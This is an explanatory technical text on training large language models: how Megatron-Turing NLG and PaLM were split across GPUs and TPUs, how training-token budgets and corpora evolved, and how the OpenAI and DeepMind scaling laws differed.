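*Megatron-LM* introduced this way of splitting a transformer in 2019. Nvidia engineers first trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters on a single V100, the A100's predecessor, which ran at 39 teraFLOP/s, or 30% of its top speed. They then split a model of 8.3 billion parameters across eight GPUs and ran 64 copies in parallel. The 512 GPUs together reached 15.1 petaFLOP/s, or about 29.5 teraFLOP/s each, which was 76% of the single GPU's speed. The method needed only a few extra communication steps in an existing program, while earlier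 systems for splitting models had required engineers to rewrite their programs.

The GPUs must exchange results in every layer and for every micro-batch, so tensor parallelism depends on very fast connections. Nvidia's servers had such connections among their eight GPUs but not between servers. Splitting a matrix among too many GPUs also leaves each one with multiplications too small to use it efficiently. Eight A100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which would hold 32 billion parameters at 20 bytes each if activations took no space. Narayanan and colleagues put the practical limit at about 20 billion.

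### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a different set of consecutive layers, called a stage. Each stage processes a micro-batch and passes the result to the next, and the backward pass runs through the stages in reverse. Because neighbouring stages exchange only these results and the corresponding gradients, pipelines can run across the slower connections between servers. According to formulas from Narayanan and colleagues, tensor parallelism in Megatron-Turing NLG required each GPU to exchange about ten times as many numbers per sequence as passed between neighbouring stages.

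Their main cost is waiting. At the start of a batch, the last stage has nothing to do until the first micro-batch has passed through all the others, and at the end the stages fall idle one by one. With MB micro-batches and PP stages, the pipeline does useful work for this fraction of the time:

efficiency = MB / (MB + PP − 1)

Running a single micro-batch through 35 stages would give an efficiency of 1/35, or 3%. Efficiency rises to about 81% with four times as many micro-batches as stages, and to about 90% with eight times as many. A model cannot have more stages than layers, and the stages need roughly equal amounts of work because the others must wait for the slowest one.

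### One copy on 280 GPUs

Megatron-Turing NLG has 105 layers. Smith and colleagues divided them into 35 stages of three layers and split each stage over the eight GPUs of one server. One copy of the model therefore occupied

8 × 35 = 280 GPUs

in 35 servers. Each GPU held about 1.9 billion parameters, which needed 38 of its 80 gigabytes. Using 21 stages of five layers would have required only 168 GPUs, but 63 gigabytes on each before any activations.

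The order of forward and backward passes also affected memory use. If a copy of the model ran the forward pass for 240 sequences before starting any backward pass, the stored layer inputs would take 60 gigabytes per GPU, and total memory use would exceed 80 gigabytes. Smith and colleagues instead alternated forward and backward passes. Each stage then had at most 35 micro-batches waiting for a backward pass, which limited the stored inputs to about 9 gigabytes.

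To use more GPUs, they added copies of the whole arrangement by data parallelism. Eight copies filled 280 servers and twelve copies filled 420.

### Training time

A batch of 1,920 sequences of 2,048 tokens contains 3.93 million tokens, so 270 billion tokens make about 68,700 batches. On 420 servers, each batch took 44.4 seconds:

68,700 × 44.4 seconds ≈ 3.05 million seconds ≈ 35 days

Smith and colleagues measured the speed with three different numbers of servers. In the table, the pipeline efficiency is calculated for micro-batches of one sequence, and the last two columns are calculated on the assumption that the GPUs ran at the measured speed throughout.

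| Servers | GPUs | Copies of the model | Sequences per copy | Pipeline efficiency | Seconds per batch | TeraFLOP/s per GPU | Days | GPU-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 2,240 | 8 | 240 | 88% | 60.1 | 126 | 48 | 2.6 |
| 350 | 2,800 | 10 | 192 | 85% | 50.2 | 121 | 40 | 2.7 |
| 420 | 3,360 | 12 | 160 | 82% | 44.4 | 113 | 35 | 2.8 |

Using 50% more GPUs made training only 35% faster, partly because the batch size stayed the same, which left each copy of the model with fewer sequences to keep its pipeline full. The formula accounts for a little over half of the drop in speed per GPU. Extra communication may explain the rest.

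The actual training run probably used the smallest of these arrangements. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, report that it used 2,240 GPUs, which implies that it took at least 48 days. Rajbhandari, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSpeed-MoE*, report around three months on over 2,000 GPUs and more than 3 million GPU-hours. But 2,000 GPUs running continuously for three months would use about 4.3 million GPU-hours, so the three months probably include time when many of the GPUs were not training the model. Smaller batches at the start of training also slowed the run, but probably by only a day or so.

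### The figure of 38,000 petaFLOP/s-days

Some lists of language models give Megatron-Turing NLG's training compute as 38,000 petaFLOP/s-days, almost four times the 9,900 that the usual formula, 6ND, gives. The larger number is roughly what the run's 3 million GPU-hours would yield if the A100s ran at top speed. They actually ran at 113 to 126 teraFLOP/s, counting the repeated forward pass. At 60.1 seconds per batch on 2,240 GPUs, the 6ND formula gives 93 teraFLOP/s per GPU. Adding a third for the repeated work and a little for attention brings this to the reported 126.

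Engineers therefore use two measures of efficiency. Hardware FLOPs utilisation counts all the arithmetic the chips perform, as a share of what they could do at top speed. Model FLOPs utilisation leaves out repeated work. On 2,240 GPUs, Megatron-Turing NLG reached about 40% by the first measure and 30% by the second. Low utilisation explains most of the gap between 9,900 and 38,000, and the rest comes from GPU-hours beyond the 2.6 million that steady running would have taken.

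The mistake matters when a list mixes the two methods. If Megatron-Turing NLG is listed at 38,000 petaFLOP/s-days and GPT-3 at 3,640, compute appears to have increased tenfold, when it increased less than threefold. Megatron-Turing NLG also ranks above PaLM, which took about three times as much compute.

### PaLM on 6,144 chips

Google trained PaLM on 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips. It groups these chips in pods, and fast links connect all the chips in a pod, not just those in the same server. A full pod has 4,096 chips, according to *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023). The engineers used data parallelism between two pods, and both data and model parallelism within each. They did not need a pipeline, so no chips sat idle waiting for one to fill.

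Narang and Chowdhery report a hardware FLOPs utilisation of 57.8% for PaLM, which they call the highest yet for a language model at this scale. The comparable figure for Megatron-Turing NLG is 40%, which also includes repeated work, unlike the 30% figure. Narang and Chowdhery attribute PaLM's utilisation to the way the work was divided and a change to the transformer. In a standard layer, the feed-forward step has to wait for the attention step, but in PaLM the two could run at the same time. Each of PaLM's chips had a top speed of 275 teraFLOP/s, and the whole machine sustained almost 1,000 petaFLOP/s, about three and a half times the speed of Megatron-Turing NLG's 2,240 GPUs.

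Broken machines are also a serious problem at this scale. Each TPU v4 host computer serves four chips, so PaLM needed 1,536 hosts. If every host worked 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, all the hosts would be working at once about a fifth of the time. Google's pods have optical switches that can route around a failed machine and connect a spare. If PaLM's chips were divided evenly between pods, the run left a quarter of each pod free.

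Much of PaLM's efficiency advantage did not depend on Google's chips. In May 2022, Korthikanti and colleagues reported a model FLOPs utilisation of 54.2% for a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s. They divided the activations more evenly among the GPUs and recomputed only those that took a lot of memory to store but little arithmetic to recompute. At that speed, training Megatron-Turing NLG on 270 billion tokens would have taken about 27 days instead of 48. However, this was a short speed test, so it did not include the hardware failures that occur over weeks of training.

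### Larger training runs

In January 2022, Rajbhandari and colleagues wrote that training a dense model three to five times larger than Megatron-Turing NLG would be infeasible in a reasonable time. They proposed mixture-of-experts models instead. One of their models matched a dense model of 6.7 billion parameters with about a fifth of the training compute, but it had 52 billion parameters to store. Google soon showed with PaLM that a run using three times the compute of Megatron-Turing NLG was practical, although it used almost all of the increase to train on more text rather than to add parameters.

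Developers have since used data parallelism to train a single model across more than one data centre. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) report in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* that Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 chips each in multiple data centres. The system kept 93% of its normal training speed after allowing for failures and recovery.

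There may be a limit to how far training can be split across chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, modelled three-month training runs and found that moving data between and within chips would start to reduce utilisation sharply above about 10²⁸ FLOP, some 4,000 times PaLM's compute. Above 10³¹ FLOP, a run would be infeasible even at low utilisation. Both limits depend on assumptions about batch size and model shape, and could be higher with larger batches or fewer, wider layers.

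## How training-token budgets changed

The number of tokens that the largest models processed in training fell before it rose. Brown and colleagues counted 250 billion tokens for BERT (2018), 2 trillion for RoBERTa (2019) and 1 trillion for T5 (2019). GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion in 2020. The largest models of the next year and a half stayed close to that, with 300 billion each for Jurassic-1 and Gopher and 270 billion for Megatron-Turing NLG. Developers then began to use more of their compute to increase the number of training tokens. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in March 2022, PaLM on 780 billion a month later and LLaMA-65B on 1.4 trillion in February 2023. Llama 2 reached 2 trillion in July 2023, matching RoBERTa's total from four years earlier.

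The early totals were high because developers trained on the same text many times. Counting each passage once, corpus size followed a different trend.

| Model | Date | Corpus (billion tokens) | Tokens seen (billions) | Average passes over the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Jun 2018 | About 1 | 80–110 | 100 |
| BERT-Large | Oct 2018 | About 4.5 | 43–131 | 10–30 |
| RoBERTa-Large | Jul 2019 | About 40 | 2,000 | 50 |
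| T5-11B | Oct 2019 | 150–190 | 1,000 | 5–7 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 499 | 300 | 0.6 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Oct 2021 | 339 | 270 | 0.8 |
| Gopher | Dec 2021 | About 2,300 | 300 | 0.13 |
| Chinchilla | Mar 2022 | About 2,300 | 1,400 | 0.6 |

The first two corpus sizes are word counts converted at about 1.4 tokens per word. The sizes for RoBERTa and T5 are converted from 160 and 750 gigabytes of text, assuming four bytes per token. From RoBERTa to GPT-3, the number of tokens processed in training fell to less than a sixth, while the corpus grew about twelvefold.

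### Checking BERT's 250 billion tokens

Brown and colleagues' figure of 250 billion training tokens for BERT is probably wrong. The million steps that Devlin and colleagues report come to at most 131 billion tokens, or 128 billion with their rounded batch size. Brown and colleagues do not explain why their figure is nearly twice as high.

Devlin and colleagues also describe the run as about 40 passes over a corpus of 3.3 billion words, or 132 billion words in total. This matches the figure of 131 billion tokens only if a word and a token are the same thing, and the paper gives the batch size as 128,000 tokens in one place and 128,000 words in another. If the corpus contained about 4.5 billion tokens, 131 billion tokens would be 29 passes.

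The shorter sequences in nine tenths of the steps bring the total down much further if every batch still had 256 of them:

900,000 × 256 × 128 + 100,000 × 256 × 512 ≈ 43 billion tokens

If Google instead put four times as many of the short sequences in each batch, the total stays at 131 billion tokens. Either way, GPT-3 was trained on two to seven times as many tokens as BERT, so the evidence that token budgets fell before GPT-3 comes from RoBERTa and T5.

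### How OpenAI assembled GPT-3's training text

Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies much of the web and publishes the results. OpenAI downloaded 41 monthly collections covering 2016 to 2019, which held 45 terabytes of compressed text. Brown and colleagues had found that raw web text was lower in quality than curated collections, so they filtered it.

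They trained a simple classifier to tell good text from raw web pages. The examples of good text came from Wikipedia, books and WebText, the collection OpenAI had made for GPT-2. The classifier gave every page a score between 0 and 1, and a program kept the page if a random number exceeded 1 minus the score. The random numbers followed a Pareto distribution with its exponent set to 9, which gives each page this chance of survival:

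P(keep) = (2 − score)⁻⁹

A page with a score of 1 was always kept. The chance of being kept was 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5 and 0.2% at zero. The random draw let in some pages that did not resemble the reference collections.

The next step removed near-duplicates. Comparing every pair of documents would have taken far too long, so the program reduced each document to ten short fingerprints, chosen so that similar documents would often share some. It then compared only documents with matching fingerprints. Removing the near-duplicates shrank the datasets by 10% on average. The program also removed WebText pages from the Common Crawl text so that they wouldn't appear twice.

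About 410 billion tokens of Common Crawl remained. Brown and colleagues give the size as 570 gigabytes, but at four bytes per token that would be only about 140 billion tokens, so this is presumably a compressed size too.

OpenAI then added Wikipedia, two collections of books and WebText2, an enlarged version of WebText. During training, it sampled each source according to a fixed weight rather than the source's size.

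| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of corpus | Share of training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 410 | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

The number of passes over a source is the number of training tokens drawn from it divided by its size in tokens. Common Crawl supplied 60% of the 300 billion training tokens and contained 410 billion, so training made 0.60 × 300 / 410 = 0.44 passes over it. Brown and colleagues accepted some overfitting to the smaller sources to get better text.

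The figures in the WebText2 row are inconsistent, since 22% of 300 billion tokens would be 3.5 passes over 19 billion, not the listed 2.9. Kaplan and colleagues had counted 22.9 billion tokens in the same collection a few months earlier, which would give 2.9 passes. OpenAI may have calculated the passes before removing duplicates and the token count afterwards.

GPT-3 has three defensible token counts. Its corpus held 499 billion tokens, and it was trained on 300 billion, of which about 240 billion were distinct. About a fifth of the training tokens were repeats, and more than half of the corpus went unused.

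### Megatron-Turing NLG's two totals

Smith and colleagues trained Megatron-Turing NLG on 270 billion tokens from a corpus of 15 sources totaling 338.6 billion. Some lists of language models give the corpus size as the number of training tokens. Using that figure in the 6ND formula raises the estimated compute by a quarter, from 9,900 to about 12,500 petaFLOP/s-days.

The corpus held more tokens than the training run used, but training went over some text several times. The sampling weights gave 3.6 passes over OpenWebText2, an open imitation of OpenAI's collection, and 3.2 over Wikipedia. Training covered only half of the Common Crawl text and a fifth of the computer code. Calculated from all 15 rows, the run used about 200 billion distinct tokens and 70 billion repeats, and left nearly 140 billion tokens unused. Smith and colleagues may have planned a longer run, because they set the learning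 rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, to decline over 340 billion tokens.

### From book collections to web crawls

GPT-1's corpus was a single collection of books. For GPT-2, OpenAI gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, using their judgement as an easy quality filter. The supply of such links was limited, and larger models needed broader sources.

The Pile, which EleutherAI published at the end of 2020, combined 22 sources, including books, scientific papers, code and web pages. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that EleutherAI's Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens, just under one pass over the Pile. Without duplicates, the Pile has 207 billion tokens, so the same training budget covers it about one and a half times.

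Smith and colleagues took 11 of their 15 sources from the Pile and added two recent Common Crawl collections to get more text. Only about a quarter of the crawled documents had any English text. The team used a filter like OpenAI's, but with an exponent of 3 instead of 9, which keeps 30% of pages with a score of 0.5. This looser filter still removed about 80% of the text, but what remained was enough to pass their target.

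Successive crawls also overlap. Only 53% of the documents in one collection and 34% in the other came from web addresses that had not appeared in earlier crawls. To find duplicates, the team gave each document 260 fingerprints in 20 groups of 13 and compared documents that matched on a whole group. If two documents have a similarity of s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of at least one such match is

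1 − (1 − s¹³)²⁰

The chance that the program picked out a pair of documents was 68% at a similarity of 0.8 and 0.2% at 0.5, so it spent little time on documents that were alike only in topic. But it also missed about a third of the pairs at 0.8, the threshold for removal.

DeepMind's MassiveText, from December 2021, was several times larger. It contained 10.5 terabytes of web pages, books, news and code, or roughly 2.3 trillion tokens. DeepMind trained Gopher on about an eighth of the collection, which left enough to train Chinchilla on almost five times as many tokens from the same source.

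Large corpora can contain much repetition. RedPajama, an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training text, had 1.21 trillion tokens. According to *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026), stricter filtering and removal of duplicates cut it to 627 billion. The same paper describes OLMo-Mix, a later open corpus of 3.9 trillion tokens, more than 95% of them from the web.

### Token budgets since 2024

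Training budgets have since grown to tens of trillions of tokens. In the table below, the figures up to February 2026 come from Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of models with open weights. The figures for the last two models come from their technical reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026).

| Model | Date | Developer | Reported training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
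| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | Meta | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | DeepSeek | 14.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Apr 2025 | Meta | 40 |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | Alibaba | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | Moonshot | 15.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Dec 2025 | Nvidia | 25 |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | Zhipu AI | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | DeepSeek | 33 |
| Motif 3 | Aug 2026 | Motif Technologies | 12.5 |

Token counts are still hard to compare at this scale. Motif 3's tokenizer fits more text into each token than most, and its developers calculate that the same text would exceed 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers they compared. Planned and actual budgets also differ. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that the Korean model used only 6.4 trillion of the roughly 8 trillion tokens planned for its first stage of training. VentureBeat reports a corpus of 20 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, a model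 from the American company Arcee, while *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion tokens of training.

Some recent totals include more than text. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens, which were a mixture of text and images, according to Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*. With K2's original 15.5 trillion, the total is about 30 trillion, but it is not directly comparable with Llama 2's 2 trillion because it includes image tokens.

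### How far repeated text helps

Developers who run short of text can train on it again. A 2023 study led by Niklas Muennighoff found that about four passes over a corpus were almost as good as fresh text. Further passes brought useful gains until about the 16th and none after the 40th, according to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026).

Muennighoff's team expressed this with a quantity called effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text. For a corpus of U unique tokens and R passes, their formula is

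effective data = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R\*))]

where R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the corpus, 16 passes 10.5 times and 40 passes about 15 times. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that effective data has a ceiling, however long training continues. With this constant, the ceiling is 16 times the corpus.

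Later experiments suggest that no single constant describes how many times data can usefully be repeated. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), researchers trained a 0.3-billion-parameter model for 100 passes on each of five datasets, ranging from 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. More passes remained useful on larger datasets.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text more directly. They trained small models once on fresh text of various lengths and compared them with models that had seen less text several times. If a repeated run on U unique tokens and D tokens in total does as well as a single pass over U′ fresh tokens, a repeated token is worth

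(U′ − U) / (D − U)

of a fresh one. The second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for those trained on 300.

Too many passes can also make a model worse, which the effective-data formula cannot represent. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. With a fixed corpus, the best number of passes fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. Repeating each part of the corpus several times in a row gave worse results than spreading the repeats out.

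These were small models, and nobody knows whether the same numbers hold at hundreds of billions of parameters. The numbers also do not apply directly to RoBERTa, whose 50 passes over its training data would look wasteful by this standard. Training a masked model can hide different words on each pass, so the prediction task is not quite the same when text is repeated.

### The supply of public text

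In a 2024 paper, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and some repetition. They expected training runs to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if budgets kept growing at the same rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of that stock.

Growth among open models has slowed since the estimate. Meta's token budget rose almost eightfold in the year from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, but roughly two years later, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's was about twice that of Llama 3.1. At that slower pace, budgets would reach 300 trillion tokens in about 2032, at the late end of the estimated range. Closed models could get there sooner, but their developers rarely publish token counts.

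*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites figures showing that web text grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, and concludes that text will be the limit. Developers can add text written by other models. Tramel lists more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens prepared for Trinity Large. But synthetic text is not yet necessary. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human writing and tried to remove AI-generated text from its sources.

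Many languages already have too little training text. *Arkios* (2026) describes a model for English and Nepali with about a billion parameters, whose developers could find only 4.18 billion unique tokens of public Nepali text, less than a thousandth of a typical training budget in 2026. They trained it on 150 billion tokens in total, repeating the Nepali text, and expected a larger model trained on the same sources to improve much more in English than in Nepali.

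## How to divide compute between parameters and tokens

Training a dense model of N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, doubling the model's size means halving its training tokens. A model that is too small soon stops gaining much from more text, while one that is too large runs out of compute when it is still improving quickly. Researchers call the split with the lowest loss compute-optimal.

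In January 2020, OpenAI researchers concluded that most of any extra compute should go into larger models. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. Most later evidence supports the DeepMind result, although developers now often train small models on far more text than either group would recommend.

### OpenAI's scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens, or 131 billion tokens per run. A model's shape had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one shaped like GPT-2, which has 48 narrower layers.

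Size mattered much more. When neither text nor training time was in short supply, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

A similar law described large models trained on a limited dataset of D tokens:

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, and doubling the dataset multiplies it by 0.94. These laws are straight lines on logarithmic axes, and the measurements stayed close to those lines over a very wide range of sizes.

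As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the larger exponent for data seems to contradict the advice to spend compute mainly on parameters. But L(D) describes models that trained on a limited dataset until their loss on unseen text stopped falling. A developer with limited compute stops much earlier. For that case, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a different formula, in which S is the number of training steps with very large batches:

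L = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

The second term shrinks about ten times as fast on a logarithmic scale. For a model with a billion parameters, the first term is about 2.3, and the second is 0.05 after 100,000 steps. More training could then reduce the loss by at most 0.05, so a larger model is the better use of compute.

By this analysis, reaching a given loss takes the least compute when a large model is trained only until its loss is about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Compared with reaching the same loss by training a smaller model to within 2% of its own eventual level, this takes 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute.

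In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." They found that the optimal model size grew as C^0.73 and the optimal number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. With ten times the compute, the optimal model would therefore be 10^0.73 = 5.4 times as large and trained on 10^0.27 = 1.9 times as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues rounded these factors to 5 and 2, while Hoffmann and colleagues later restated their recommendation as 5.5 and 1.8, the figures usually quoted. Most of the additional tokens could go into larger batches, so training would need hardly any more steps.

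Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain the laws and knew they could not hold indefinitely. Because tokens grew so slowly, the law for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. The two predictions crossed at roughly 10,000 petaFLOP/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though each figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. Four months later, GPT-3 used more than a third of that compute.

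### How closely GPT-3 followed the advice

GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute as Turing-NLG, the largest dense model before it. According to the 2020 exponents, the best use of this increase was about 9 times as many parameters and 2.2 times as many tokens. GPT-3 had 10 times as many parameters as Turing-NLG and was trained on 1.9 times as many tokens.

The full formula also gives a specific size:

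N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × C^0.73

Here C is in petaFLOP/s-days and assumes very small batches, which use compute most efficiently. Kaplan and colleagues recommended larger batches, which save time but double the compute. Halving GPT-3's 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days to account for this gives an optimum of about 310 billion parameters. The full compute could train a model of that size on 170 billion tokens. GPT-3 was therefore smaller than the formula's optimum and trained on more text, although its 1.7 tokens per parameter would soon be considered very low. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was closer to the formula's optimum of about 650 billion for its compute.

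Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. GPT-3 was just outside this range.

Brown and colleagues found that loss continued to follow a power law in compute across 14 models, from 100,000 parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. This supported the idea that larger models would keep improving, but it could not show whether smaller models trained on more text would have done better. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), the 2020 scaling law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, including Jurassic-1.

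### DeepMind's 400 training runs

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways.

In the training-curve method, the researchers trained models of fixed sizes, each for four different lengths of time. For each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and number of training tokens. They then fitted a power law to the results.

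For its fixed-compute method, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used nine compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of several sizes with each. Within a budget, smaller models were trained on more tokens. The losses for each budget formed a U-shaped curve when plotted against model size, and a parabola fitted to the points estimated the size with the lowest loss.

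The loss-formula method fitted a single equation to the final losses of all these runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The best split follows from this equation. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves N as the only unknown for a given amount of compute. The loss is lowest where

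αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the optimum, 1% more parameters would reduce the loss by the same amount as 1% more tokens. Solving for N shows that the optimal number of parameters grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β were equal, the exponent would be one half.

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed compute | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Loss formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
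| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

With exponents of 0.5, ten times the compute allows about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. The result also held for other kinds of text. The fixed-compute method gave a parameter exponent of 0.50 on C4, a filtered web collection, and 0.53 on computer code.

Hoffmann and colleagues then compared the two recommendations at 10²¹ FLOP. The optimal model size was 4.68 billion parameters under the 2020 law and 2.86 billion under the training-curve method. They trained models of 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters, which left enough compute for about 35 billion and 60 billion tokens, respectively. The smaller model had the lower final loss.

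### Chinchilla against Gopher

The larger test used the compute budget of Gopher, DeepMind's model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The three methods estimated that the best size for that budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the upper end and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher, so the budgets were nearly equal.

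Chinchilla averaged 65.1% on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied language tests, compared with 54.4% for Gopher. It did worse than Gopher on only four. On MMLU, Chinchilla scored higher in 51 of the 57 subjects, the same in two and lower in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On a high-school reading test, it answered 82.3% of questions correctly, compared with 71.6% for Gopher. The gains were smaller on some common-sense tests, and the two models tied at 81.8% on one about everyday physical situations.

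Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on three of the four common-sense tests for which both had results, with about two thirds of the training compute and less than a seventh of the parameters. It was a quarter of Gopher's size, so it also needed much less compute to run.

The comparison has some weaknesses. DeepMind also changed the optimizer, the tokenizer and the way it stored parameters during training. In tests on smaller models, the new optimizer and storage lowered the loss, so they probably account for some of Chinchilla's advantage. Chinchilla was also trained on almost five times as much text, which may have included more of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore gave less weight to tests of text prediction than to MMLU and BIG-bench, where they thought leakage was less of a concern. They had no comparable pair of runs between the small experiments and these two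 models in size. Still, the advantage was large and appeared on many kinds of test, as the scaling law had predicted.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The training-curve method gives nearly the same ratio at every model size, from 20.2 billion tokens for 1 billion parameters to 21.2 trillion tokens for 1 trillion parameters. These figures are the source of the rule that a compute-optimal model needs about 20 tokens per parameter.

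With D = 20N, the formula for compute becomes C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so

N = √(C/120)

Using the figure of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP that DeepMind gave for Gopher:

√(5.76 × 10²³ / 120) = √(4.8 × 10²¹) ≈ 69 billion parameters

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the optimum is about 1.4 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind used to train it. The same calculation shows how far other models were from the optimum.

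| Model | Compute (10²³ FLOP) | Actual parameters (billions) | Actual tokens (trillions) | Optimal parameters (billions) | Optimal tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 | 175 | 0.30 | 51 | 1.0 |
| Gopher | 5.76 | 280 | 0.30 | 69 | 1.4 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.6 | 530 | 0.27 | 85 | 1.7 |
| PaLM | 25.3 | 540 | 0.78 | 145 | 2.9 |

By this rule, GPT-3 was more than three times too large for its compute and Megatron-Turing NLG more than six times. PaLM was almost four times too large, although Google trained it on more than twice as many tokens as GPT-3.

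The loss formula shows where the oversized models lost out. With the constants printed in the DeepMind paper, the predicted losses are:

Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937

The second number in each sum is the loss due to limited size and the third is the loss due to limited text. Gopher's extra parameters make its loss 0.031 lower than Chinchilla's, but having less text makes it 0.088 higher. Chinchilla's slightly larger compute budget explains only about a tenth of the difference between the totals. The formula predicts a loss of 1.924 for PaLM, only 0.013 below Chinchilla's, even though PaLM used more than four times the compute. Google used different text and a modified transformer, so this last comparison is only rough.

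### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the main cause was OpenAI's learning rate schedule. Training programs usually raise the learning rate during a short warmup and then lower it gradually until the end of the run. OpenAI used the same schedule for all models, designed for 131 billion tokens, and took losses from partway through to represent shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were higher than they would have been with a schedule matched to the shorter run.

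"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also pointed to the size of OpenAI's models, many of which had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million. The relation between compute and optimal size curves slightly, so extending a straight line from small models gives the wrong size for large ones.

Porian and colleagues tested the learning-rate explanation by reproducing OpenAI's result and changing one part of the method at a time. They trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and analysed more than 900 runs. The table gives the exponent for parameters on one of their two datasets. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above, except that the last row drops learning-rate decay.

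| Method | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of OpenAI's method | 0.84 |
| Counting the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size, learning rate and optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's final list of numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI had left this layer out of its compute estimates. It accounted for about 10% of the compute for the largest models in the experiment but about 90% for the smallest.

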